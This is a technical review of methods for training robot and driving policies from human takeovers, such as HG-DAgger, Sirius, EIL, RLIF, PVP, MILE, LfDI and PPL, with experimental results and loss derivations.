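The researchers studied robot arm tasks, which often contain a bottleneck that requires a precise series of movements. For example, an arm putting a pod into a coffee machine will hit the rim if it is slightly off. Remote operators controlled a simulated arm by moving a smartphone through the air. They tended to take over when the arm had trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it was through, so their corrections covered the hardest part of the task. On a coffee task and a threading task, policies trained on these data did better than policies trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations. The weighting also did better than the other methods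 the researchers tried for using the takeovers.

But the agent's own steps include the ones that made the takeover necessary. If the car drifts left for 18 steps before the person grabs the wheel, Intervention Weighted Regression trains the policy to copy the drift, though with less weight than the rescue. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) designed Sirius, the system described in *Robot Learning on the Job*, to try to avoid this. They reasoned that a robot usually behaves sensibly when nobody interferes, but that the moments before a takeover are suspect because the person evidently thought it was about to fail. Sirius therefore puts those moments in a separate class that has minimal influence on training. Later researchers who rebuilt the method gave that class zero weight.

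The table shows how the three methods treat a run in which the car drifts from the start, and the person takes over at step 18 and hands back control at step 31. Sirius is assumed to exclude the 15 steps before a takeover.

| Part of the run | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 2, agent drifting | Discards | Copies, low weight | Copies, low weight |
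| Steps 3 to 17, agent drifting | Discards | Copies, low weight | Ignores |
| Steps 18 to 30, person steering | Copies | Copies, high weight | Copies, high weight |
| Step 31 onward, agent driving again | Discards | Copies, low weight | Copies, low weight |

Sirius still copies the first three steps of the drift because they came before its window. Giving a step zero weight removes it from training but does nothing to make the agent less likely to take it, whereas methods that learn from the timing of a takeover do try to discourage such steps.

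Liu and colleagues reported that Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on real robots, over two tasks in each setting. It could also discard 85 percent of its stored data without doing worse.

### Newer tests of copying and discarding

More recent experiments give less support to copying the agent's own steps. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built a correction system for mobile two-armed robots. The operator holds a pair of motorized model arms that follow the robot's movements, and takes control of the robot by touching a grip. The system labels every recorded frame as demonstration, takeover, ordinary autonomous operation, or part of the 15 frames just before a takeover (half a second at 30 frames a second).

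The researchers used these labels to train policies on different parts of the data for two simulated tasks. In one, a robot opened a fridge and then picked up a radio. In the other, a robot arm put two strawberries into a bowl. For each method, the researchers collected 25 corrected runs with that method's policy, retrained the policy, and repeated this until they had 100 runs. The table gives the final success rates in percent.

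| Training data | Fridge and radio | Strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 39.6 | 53.2 |
| 100 extra demonstrations | 30.4 | 55.6 |
| Everything recorded, equally weighted | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Sirius weighting | 71.6 | 78.8 |
| Original policy left as it was, with a second network trained to add corrections | 19.6 | 46.8 |
| Demonstrations and takeovers only, as in HG-DAgger | 90.0 | 92.8 |

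Copying everything worked almost as well as HG-DAgger on the fridge task, but on the strawberry task it left the policy far worse than before it had any corrections. One task used a large pretrained model and the other a much smaller network trained only on that task. This difference may explain some of the contrast, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the task.

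Small differences in this table mean little. The researchers tested each trained policy under five sets of random starting conditions but did not train it five times, so the effect of luck in training is unknown. The Sirius policy for the strawberry task fell to 37.6 percent after the third round and recovered to 78.8 percent after the fourth, which suggests that the effect can be large. In both tasks, a motion-planning program produced the corrective movements, and the human only decided when they began and ended.

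On the six tasks with physical robots, people made the corrections. Across all eight tasks, the average success rate was 25.6 percent with the original demonstrations, 58.3 percent with 100 extra demonstrations, and 93.9 percent with 100 corrected runs under HG-DAgger. Since the number of added runs was the same, the advantage of the corrected runs must come from what they contained. The physical robots had only 25 test runs per condition, but that small number can't explain an average gap of 35 points.

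*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) offers an alternative to copying the agent's steps or discarding them. Its method, SeRA, keeps the states the agent visited but replaces the actions it took there. Later versions of the policy have learned from more corrections, so the program runs them on the old states and records the actions they choose. In effect, a later policy does the labeling that the expert does in DAgger.

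The later policy may also be wrong, so SeRA has two safeguards. It accepts a new label only if at least ten later versions of the policy exist and their actions are close together. It also counts any action as acceptable if it is at least as close to the new label as the old action was, instead of training the policy to match the label exactly. Suppose the agent once steered 0.2 to the left and the new label is 0.1 to the right. Any action from 0.2 left to 0.4 right is then acceptable, and the policy settles within this range as it learns from many such overlapping ranges.

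Both safeguards were necessary. In a simulated assembly task with a fixed dataset, SeRA succeeded 98.9 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 9.5 percent without the agreement test and to 36.3 percent with nearly exact targets, but it was still 97.1 percent without any relabeling. On tasks like this one, most of the benefit came from the human corrections, including short fragments that the baseline threw away. Relabeling helped more when the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place and collected its own data as it learned, raising success from 71.0 to 79.8 percent.

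Li and colleagues also rebuilt Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius on top of their baseline, which learns only from unbroken stretches of human correction. When the robot collected data as it learned, both methods did worse than the baseline on all five simulated tasks. On a real robot that picked two tomatoes from a plant, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, the version without relabeling in 12, and the baseline in 8. The difference between 16 and 12 could easily be due to chance. Sirius did slightly better than the baseline on this task, while Intervention Weighted Regression did worst and failed every time the top tomato was at the back of the plant.

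These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier successes of both methods. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the rebuilt versions used newer kinds of policy than the originals and the researchers who rebuilt them were testing a competing method. But Ai and colleagues, who had no new learning rule to promote, also found that the older approach of keeping only the person's steps was the safest choice.

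### The states nobody corrected

Discarding the agent's steps, however, leaves the policy with human examples only for the states where the person acted. Suppose the person takes over at step 18 and straightens the car. The car then never reaches the positions it was heading for at steps 19 to 22, so the training data contain no correction for them. On its next run, the retrained policy may straighten a little too late and end up in those positions. Unless the network generalizes from the correction at step 18, the car will keep drifting.

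*A Survey on Intervention-based Learning* notes that an agent trained with HG-DAgger might imitate the person's recoveries perfectly and still have no incentive to avoid the situations that require them. A car trained this way could keep drifting toward the line and swerving back for the whole journey. SeRA can improve the actions in states that the agent has recorded, but it can't relabel actions in states that the agent never reached because the person took over.

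Further rounds of training could fill the gap. If the retrained car reaches the positions at steps 19 to 22, the person will take over there, and the next round will include them. Ai and colleagues tested this by collecting 100 corrected runs either all at once or in four rounds with retraining in between. With HG-DAgger, the four rounds did better by 10.0 points on the fridge task and 3.6 on the strawberry task. Over the four rounds, the time operators spent in control per run fell by an average of 72 percent across the eight tasks. The remaining difficulties were in specific parts of a task. When the robot packed books into a basket, for example, operators soon had much less to correct as it picked up the books, but in the fourth round they still often stepped in when it lifted the basket.

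But the 72 percent does not include the time operators spent watching, which the researchers did not measure. A run on the physical two-armed robot took 83 seconds on average, so 100 runs come to about 2.3 hours of continuous attention per task, plus the time to reset the room after each run. Each retraining of the large model took another seven hours on eight data-center GPUs.

Later rounds also yield fewer corrections. A mistake that happens once in 50 runs has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing in a round of 25, and then nobody can correct it. The same problem made the Blocker so hard to train on a careful agent. The agent also has to make the mistake again before anyone can correct it in a new position. On a physical machine, every repeat is another chance that the person will react too late.

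## What can the agent learn from when a person steps in?

A correction can prevent an accident and still be a poor example to copy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies this driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation.

The timing of the driver's braking is more useful evidence than the braking itself. It suggests that the car had been going wrong in the seconds before. If the driver did not intervene in the minute before that, the car was probably driving acceptably then. Neither inference depends on the driver's skill, and Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Several methods therefore use takeovers, and their absence, as evidence about the agent's own steps.

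### Good enough, bad and corrected

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assume that a supervisor leaves the agent alone while its behavior is good enough, even if the supervisor would have acted differently, and takes over when it is not.

Under their method, EIL, the agent learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and always picks the action with the lowest cost. This is a kind of value function with the sign reversed, although it does not add up future rewards. Each run supplies three kinds of constraint on it:

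- The agent's steps well before a takeover, or in a run without one, were good enough, so $Q(s,a) \le B$.
- The agent's steps just before a takeover were bad, so $Q(s,a) > B$.
- During a takeover the person's action was the best available, so $Q(s,a_h) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$.

The threshold $B$ can be any fixed number, and the researchers used 0. Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size. Suppose the person takes over the drifting car at step 18, and the program counts the 15 steps before that as bad. If the network gives the drift at step 10 a cost of −0.4, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises the cost toward zero. If it gives the drift at step 1 a cost of 0.3, training lowers the cost, because step 1 comes before those 15 steps and counts as good enough. EIL discourages the steps just before a takeover, whereas Sirius largely ignores them.

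The length of the window is a guess about where the trouble began. Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that planned its path 15 steps, or about 3 meters, ahead. They made the window the same length because a car that ends up somewhere bad has usually had a planned path leading there for about 15 steps. They report that if the window is badly chosen, performance declines gradually toward that of HG-DAgger, which uses only the third constraint.

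The car had to learn a sharp right turn from a very poor starting policy and one full demonstration. A human expert supervised it.

| Method | Steps of human control until the car reliably avoided collisions | All steps until then | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Not achieved in 1,680 | Not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
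| Human driver | | | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped the collisions sooner, but the car wove from side to side because its training data was mostly abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the expert had not intervened. In simulation, EIL outperformed the other methods for any amount of data. The physical test covers one car, one corner and one expert, so it mainly illustrates how the two methods differ.

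Spencer and colleagues also proved that the first two constraints can be enough without the third, so a supervisor who can only press a stop button can still teach the agent to behave acceptably. Like the proof for DAgger, this one assumes convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

### Carrying a penalty back in time

EIL counts the drift at step 3 as fully bad and the drift at step 2 as fully good. RLIF, Luo and colleagues' method, avoids this sharp boundary by using reinforcement learning. It gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last action before the person steps in and 0 to every other action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then works out how much earlier actions contributed to the intervention.

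Let $\gamma$ be the discount, the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. If the current policy is certain to carry on until the person steps in, an action $k$ steps before the penalized one has the value

$$Q = -\gamma^{k}$$

When the person takes over at step 18, the program gives the drift at step 17 a penalty of −1. With a discount of 0.9, the value is about −0.59 five steps earlier, at step 12, and about −0.12 twenty steps earlier, three steps before the drift began.

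A slightly negative value on a step that didn't cause the takeover does no harm by itself, because the agent compares actions within the same state. Before the drift begins, every action may be followed by the same drift, so none has a lower value than the others. At step 12, straightening the wheel leads to no takeover and has a value of 0, while drifting has a value of −0.59, so the agent comes to prefer straightening. It can only make this comparison if it has tried straightening or if the network generalizes from a similar state.

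The discount factor determines how quickly the penalty for an intervention shrinks at earlier steps. At 0.99, a common setting, a penalty of −1 is still −0.82 twenty steps earlier. If the supervisor tends to react late, the discount factor needs to be high, or little of the penalty will reach the original mistake.

These values also change as the agent improves. Once the car reliably straightens at step 17, the person no longer steps in, and the penalty for drifting at step 12 disappears. The agent then has little reason to stop drifting sooner, except for the risk of occasionally straightening too late. An agent trained this way learns to avoid takeovers, so it can become only as careful as its supervisor requires.

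### Values for human and rejected actions

RLIF makes no special use of what the person did after stepping in. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain why it doesn't work to add a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each action the person rejected. To learn from a reward, the algorithm needs to know which state followed the action. The agent never carried out the rejected action, so that state is unknown, and trying the action to find out might be dangerous. That leaves only the +1 for human actions, which the agent can collect by behaving badly, because the person then takes over. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful however much the person intervened.

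Proxy Value Propagation, or PVP, sets the values directly instead of the rewards. For each step of a takeover, training minimizes

$$\bigl(Q(s,a_h)-1\bigr)^2+\bigl(Q(s,a_n)+1\bigr)^2$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action and $a_n$ is what the agent would have done. Here a high $Q$ is good. Multiplying out the squares gives $Q(s,a_h)^2 + Q(s,a_n)^2 + 2 + 2\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr)$. The last term pushes the two values apart, and the squared terms keep them from growing without limit.

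The program then spreads these values to other steps by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each action to match the value of what came next. Since there is no reward, the target for an action that led from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), an earlier method from the same research group, also raises the values of human actions, lowers those of rejected actions and spreads both in this way. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) note in *MILE* that it adds a penalty to discourage takeovers. Luo and colleagues point out that HACO assumes an optimal expert.

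The formula can assign a positive value to an error just before a takeover, because the error led to a state in which the agent has learned a good action. Suppose that at step 18, steering right has a value of +1 and drifting has a value of −1. With a discount of 0.9, the target for drifting at step 17 is 0.9 times the value of the best action at step 18, or +0.9. When actions are continuous, as in steering, algorithms usually use the action the current policy would take instead of the best one. The target is then −0.9 as long as the policy would also drift at step 18, and +0.9 once it has learned to steer right there.

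PVP therefore assigns lasting negative values only to the rejected actions. This fits Peng and colleagues' view that any step the person did not interrupt was what the person wanted. The agent may still learn to avoid drifting in earlier steps, because step 17 looks much like step 18 and the network generalizes. But in principle the positive values also raise the value of states that lead to takeovers, which creates a weaker form of the incentive that ruined the reward scheme.

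Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, created PVP4Real by adding behavior cloning on the person's actions, which keeps the policy closer to human behavior. In MetaDrive, with a trained program as the supervisor, PVP4Real completed more of the task than EIL or HACO and needed less intervention. Its only reported advantage over PVP was that it needed less intervention.

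Two physical robots also learned from scratch, each with about seven minutes of supervision. A delivery robot in a corridor passed static obstacles in 85 percent of trials and moving people in 90 percent, compared with 50 and 45 percent for a policy cloned from the same amount of human demonstration. A four-legged robot following a person kept up through a sharp turn in all 20 trials, although its training had included no sharp turns. The cloned policy failed every time. The physical robots were compared only with behavior cloning, so these trials can't show how much the learned values contributed. Copying corrections alone, as HG-DAgger does, might have produced much of the gain.

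### Does behavior get worse before a takeover?

EIL and RLIF both assume that something was going wrong before the person stepped in. Luo and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by using simulated supervisors whose skill and timing they could control. Each supervisor had a policy for choosing actions and a separate value function for judging them. In one condition, the supervisor stepped in with high probability, typically 95 percent, when its own action scored higher than the agent's by a set margin, and with low probability, typically 5 percent, when it didn't. In a second condition, it stepped in at random moments.

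The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand and making two simulated legged robots, a walker and a hopper, move forward. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, judged timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
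| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With a supervisor that scored 15 on the hopper, HG-DAgger reached 25 and RLIF reached 108. An agent that copies a weak supervisor will usually stay weak, but RLIF only needs the supervisor to step in at the right moments. The weakest supervisors in this experiment could judge far better than they could act, like a passenger who can't drive but knows when the car is too close to the edge. The trained policies got worse when the researchers made the judging function less accurate, so the results don't apply to a supervisor who both judges and acts badly.

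Random timing clearly hurt performance on the pen task and with the weak walker supervisor. On the hopper, though, RLIF scored 75 or more even when the timing carried no information. Some of its success there must have come from something else, possibly the small set of recorded data it started with or the supervisor's actions.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes in total, the arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters in every test. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95 percent success. Human timing was evidently good enough for these two tasks.

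Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied how a person's opinion of the agent changes before they step in, using 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They turned each correction into preference pairs and trained value functions to agree with them. For the period after the correction, the pairs ranked the person's chosen path above the robot's planned path at 30 matching points. For the period before it, they tried two assumptions. The first was that the value of the robot's behavior falls at every step until the person steps in, and the second was that it rises to a peak and then falls, as when a robot starts well and later goes wrong.

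The first test was to infer the task's goal from a correction. Pairs from after the correction worked best among the separate sets, with an error of 0.07, where 0 is a perfect match. The error was 0.16 for the steadily falling values and 0.24 for the peaked values.

The second test was to forecast how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The steadily falling values did best, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds over several settings, compared with 1.11 for the peaked values and 1.18 for the pairs from after the correction. Shuffling the values made forecasts from both kinds of pre-correction preferences worse, so their order matters as well as their size.

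A pair of value functions, one from each side of the correction, had the lowest error at inferring the goal and the second lowest at forecasting, but it did not differ significantly from the steadily falling values alone on either test. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Comparing each moment only with the next one worked better than comparing all pairs of moments. Wang and Fitzgerald take this as a sign that a takeover reveals more about recent changes in the robot's behavior than about the whole run.

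These results are only weak evidence that behavior gets worse before a takeover. Training required the value to fall as the takeover approached, so the network may have learned something like a countdown from features such as the distance to the goal. A countdown would forecast the takeover well even if the person's opinion of the robot's behavior had dropped suddenly at the end. Every run in the dataset also contained a correction, so the forecasts estimate when a person will step in, not whether they will. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to train a policy, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve a robot's behavior or reduce the need for corrections.

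Some takeovers don't follow a decline. If a child runs into the road and the driver brakes, the car may have been driving well until then. EIL would still label the previous 15 steps as bad, and RLIF would pass some of the penalty back to them. More data should help, because the same ordinary driving usually ends without a takeover. RLIF's estimate of its value then averages out close to zero, and EIL labels it good much more often than bad. With only a few dozen takeovers, one such event can have much more influence.

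### Does silence mean approval?

A supervisor may also do nothing because they are distracted or very tolerant. Spencer and colleagues varied the tolerance of a simulated expert and found that a middle setting worked best. A very tolerant expert almost never stepped in, so the agent received few objections or demonstrations. A very strict one kept the agent from making mistakes it could have learned from, and had to supply more data. In another experiment, the expert judged similar-looking states inconsistently, treating some bad states as good and some good states as bad. EIL learned quickly at first but stopped improving.

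Korkmaz and Bıyık replaced the simple rule with a model of how a person decides. In MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning), the person cannot see the robot's next action and has to predict it. They step in if their own action seems enough of an improvement to be worth the effort:

$$P(\text{step in} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\bigl(Q(s,a_h) - \bar{Q}(s) - c\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose steering right is worth 5, drifting is worth 1, and the person is sure the car will drift, so the gain is 4. If $c$ is 3, the person steps in with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84 percent. If awkward controls raise $c$ to 5, the probability falls to $\Phi(-1)$, or 16 percent. In the second case, the person probably won't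 step in even if the mistake is serious, so the agent should not infer much from the lack of intervention.

The researchers assume that the person picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities, so the program can use the policy's probabilities without learning $Q$. It trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks predict when the person stepped in, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts what the person did.

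With 15 episodes of training data, MILE beat every other method on two of four simulated tasks, tied with several on a third, and tied with RLIF on the fourth. But it had an advantage, because the simulated supervisors stepped in according to the same model that MILE uses to interpret them. In a more informative test with a real person, a robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three runs each, while the other imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten participants, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network did.

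The model still simplifies how people behave. The researchers choose $c$ for each task rather than measuring it for each supervisor. They also acknowledge that the model uses only the present state, whereas a real person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

When a person waits like this, the lack of an intervention can mislead the agent. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 when a programmed expert stepped in promptly, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections mostly show the agent how to escape serious trouble, with few examples of how to avoid it.

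A longer window of blame does not solve the problem, because a long window contains both harmless steps and mistakes. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the person, after each takeover, how late it was. The person chooses one of four levels:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. The agent had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. The run was about to end unless someone acted at once.
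4. The crash had already happened or nobody could prevent it.

LfDI (Learning from Delayed Intervention) treats the level at which a person steps in as the amount of error they tolerated. Suppose the person took over at level 3 in one stretch of driving and did nothing in another, where they would have stepped in at level 1. The first stretch must have contained more error, so the program records it as the worse of the two. If the person had been so inattentive during the second stretch that only a level 4 problem would have made them act, either stretch could have contained more error, so the program draws no conclusion. A network learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons. It also learns from human actions with random noise added, where the cost has to match the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the person and to keep its cost low in all recorded states, including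 those without a human action.

Human experts supervised the agent on three simulated roads. The table gives the percentage of test runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Road | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34 | 85 | 100 |
| Roundabout | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| Intersection | 40 | 45 | 44 |

On the highway, the car trained with EIL was the fastest but failed in every run. Zhu and colleagues explain that the expert had let many mistakes pass before stepping in, so EIL counted dangerous driving as good. This is strong evidence against treating a lack of intervention as approval when supervisors are slow, although the researchers had adapted EIL themselves for the comparison. At the intersection, the three methods performed similarly, and the difference between LfDI and HG-DAgger was small relative to the variation in the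 results.

LfDI also had more information, because it learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which any failure automatically counted as level 4. Without these runs, its failure rate on the highway rose from 34 to 50 percent. When the program used the researchers' planned level of delay instead of the person's own answer, the rate was 58 percent. Both rates are still well below HG-DAgger's 85 percent. However, the person had to judge their own lateness for each of the more than 2,200 takeovers in the highway experiment.

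Some of the delays were deliberate, because the researchers told the experts to tolerate larger errors as training went on, to imitate a supervisor who comes to trust an improving agent. Experts also delayed without being told to. Sometimes they reacted too slowly, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would correct it. If trust grows in this way, a minute without intervention is weaker evidence of good driving late in training than at the start, but EIL adds both to the same dataset with the same label.

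## How can one intervention teach the agent about states it has not reached?

Methods that copy corrections or evaluate the steps before a takeover learn only from states that the agent reached. The earlier the person takes over, the fewer of the risky states ahead appear in the data.

Researchers have tried to teach agents about states they have not reached by predicting or generating those states. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) predicts where the agent was heading and applies the person's correction there too. An older method, ReQueST, generates hypothetical sequences of behavior for a person to judge.

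### Applying a correction to forecast states

Cai and colleagues built PPL around a forecast of the next $H$ time steps. In their experiments $H$ is 10, which is one second of driving. Each second, PPL goes through these steps:

1. The agent's policy proposes an action for the present state.
2. The program forecasts the next $H$ states, assuming that the agent simply repeats this action.
3. The screen shows the forecast path as a line of dots. In the driving task the dots are red if the path leads to a collision and green if it is safe.
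4. The person decides whether to take over. If they do not, the agent drives on with its own policy.
5. At each step of a takeover, the program records the present state and the person's action. It also samples the action that the agent would have taken there and forecasts the $L$ states that would follow if the agent repeated it.
6. The program stores a preference pair for the present state and one for each of the $L$ forecast states. A preference pair is two actions for the same state with a label saying which is better, and here the person's action is always the better one.

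The program updates the policy throughout the session. The number $L$ is the preference horizon, and it can be at most $H$.

Suppose the drifting car's forecasts appear at steps 8 and 18. The first covers steps 9 to 18, when the car is still in its lane, so the person does nothing. The second ends with the car hitting the barrier at step 28, so the person takes over and straightens the wheel. With $L = 4$, the program stores five pairs from this one action, which rank straightening above drifting in the real state at step 18 and in the forecast states for steps 19 to 22. A ten-step takeover produces 50 pairs.

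The program has no record of what the person would have done at step 22, so it copies the action from step 18. By step 22 the car would be over the line, and the person would probably steer right instead of just straightening the wheel. The label is still correct as a comparison, because straightening is better than continuing to drift. The same label would be useless at step 27, when a crash is unavoidable. If the road began to bend left at step 22, the label would be wrong, because it would teach the agent to drive straight on when it should steer slightly left.

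In most of the experiments, the program made its forecasts by running the simulator ahead, which is not possible on a real road. Cai and colleagues therefore also tried the kinematic bicycle model, a simple formula that predicts only the motion of the agent's own car, and assumed that all other traffic stands still.

### The two losses

PPL trains the policy $\pi$ on the sum of two losses. One is the usual behavior cloning loss, the average of $-\log \pi(a_h \mid s)$ over the steps that the person controlled. The other uses the preference pairs:

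$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{s},a_h,a_n)}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the stored pairs. The state $\tilde{s}$ is either the present state or a forecast one, $a_h$ is the person's action and $a_n$ is the agent's. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, which Cai and colleagues set to 0.1. The formula comes from Contrastive Preference Optimization, a method for improving language models' machine translation. Such methods usually need people to compare pairs of outputs, but PPL gets its comparisons from the takeovers.

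If the policy gives straightening a log-probability of −2 and drifting a log-probability of −1 in the forecast state at step 20, drifting is about 2.7 times as likely as straightening. Multiplying the difference of −1 by $\beta = 0.1$ gives −0.1. Since $\sigma(-0.1)$ is 0.475, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.475$, or 0.744. The loss would be 0.644 if the two log-probabilities were swapped, so training moves probability from drifting to straightening in a state that the car never reached.

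With such a small $\beta$, the loss changes slowly. Its slope is about 0.053 when the ranking is wrong by this much and 0.048 when it is right by the same amount, so training keeps widening the gap between the two actions long after it has ranked them correctly.

The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. A policy that assigns log-probabilities of −10 to straightening and −11 to drifting also has a loss of 0.644, although it would almost always do something else, possibly worse than either. The behavior cloning loss limits this problem because it raises the probability of the person's action itself. But it does so only in states where the person drove, so PPL relies on the network to generalize to the forecast states.

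### How far ahead should the lesson reach?

Cai and colleagues analyzed the choice of $L$ by proving a bound on how much worse the agent can be than the person. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total discounted reward (in the bound for DAgger it was a cost). PPL doesn't train on any reward, so $J$ serves only to score the policies. The bound also uses these quantities:

- $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the difference between the states in the preference data and the states that the agent visits when it drives alone.
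- $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the label error, the average difference between the pairs stored for a state and the pairs that would result if the person and the agent each chose an action in that state.
- $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimization error, the amount by which the agent's preference loss exceeds that of the person's policy.
- $U$ is the most that the choice of a single action can change the total reward if the person drives afterwards.
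- $M$ is the most that the log-probabilities of two actions in the same state can differ, under either policy.

Both $\delta$ terms are total variation distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With $\gamma$ as the discount, the bound is

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{opt}} + 4(\beta M + \log 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta} + \frac{\beta M^2}{8}} + 2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

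The agent's shortfall depends on how much worse its actions are than the person's in the states the agent visits. The proof replaces those states with the states in the preference data, which adds the $2\delta_{\text{dist}}$ term. In the preference data, the distance between the two policies limits the shortfall, and a low preference loss keeps the policies close if the labels are accurate. When labels are inaccurate, a low loss is a weaker guarantee that the policies are close, which is why $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ appears under the square root.

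Cai and colleagues argue that the preference horizon $L$ affects both $\delta$ terms, although it does not appear in the formula. A longer horizon adds more of the states that the agent would have reached without help, so $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ should fall. It also copies the person's action to states further from the one where they chose it, so $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ should rise. A good value of $L$ balances these two effects.

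To see what the bound implies in numbers, take $\beta = 0.1$, $M = 1$, no optimization error and a label error of 0.1. The square-root term is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{4(0.1 + 0.693)\times 0.1}{0.2} + \frac{0.1}{8}} \approx 1.26$$

This term is meant to bound the average total variation distance between the two policies, which can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1.26 gives no information. The term falls below 1 only if the label error is below about 0.06. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01, with everything else the same, raises the term to 3.75.

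These values are also optimistic. If $M$ is 1, no action can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another in the same state, but a well-trained driver strongly prefers some actions. A policy that straightens 99 percent of the time and drifts 1 percent needs an $M$ of at least 4.6. Steering is continuous and the driving state has 259 numbers, so the program will almost never store the same state twice. Almost every stored state therefore has only one recorded pair, and the total variation distance between one pair and a continuous range of possible pairs is 1, however good the label is.

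The definition of label error is also stricter than training requires. At step 22 the person would steer right, so a stored label that favors straightening counts as an error, even though straightening is better than drifting. PPL can therefore learn something useful from labels that count as errors in the theorem. The other $\delta$ term may stay large at any horizon, because the preference data come only from takeovers and the forecasts that start from them, while most of a drive is uneventful.

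The analysis identifies the two errors to balance when choosing $L$, but nobody can use it to calculate the best value or predict how well the agent will drive. Cai and colleagues say on their project page that it explains how to select $L$, but they had to try different values to find the best one. In MetaDrive, success rose as $L$ went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at longer horizons. The best value, 4 steps, is less than half a second of driving. Agents with an $L$ of 3, 4 or 5 did better after 10,000 training steps than agents trained for 15,000 steps with Proxy Value Propagation, which assigns values directly to human and rejected actions. The exact value therefore mattered little within that range. For a task in which a robot arm places a metal ring over a peg, Cai and colleagues used 6.

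### Results with human supervisors

In the main experiment, human supervisors used a game controller to take over from agents driving in MetaDrive. Training lasted 10,000 steps, and for PPL the whole session took 12 minutes. The agents then drove alone on roads that had not appeared in training. The table compares PPL with methods from earlier sections.

| Method | Successful drives (percent) | Average share of route completed (percent) | Steps of human control during training |
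|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76 | 90 | 2,900 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 46 | 71 | 4,900 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45 | 62 | 3,200 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 23 | 62 | 5,200 |
| HACO | 11 | 45 | 6,300 |
| EIL | 1 | 40 | 6,900 |

PPL succeeded far more often than the next best method and needed about 40 percent fewer human steps. ThriftyDAgger, which automatically determines when to request human help, needed only slightly more human control than PPL, so PPL's main advantage over it was that the agent drove better.

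The participants were five university students with driving licenses and video game experience. They practiced until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Cai and colleagues trained each method five times, and the success rates of the top two methods varied by 7 or 8 points, so luck in training is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. But they do not report which participants supervised which method, or in what order. A person who had already supervised several agents might have been quicker with the next one.

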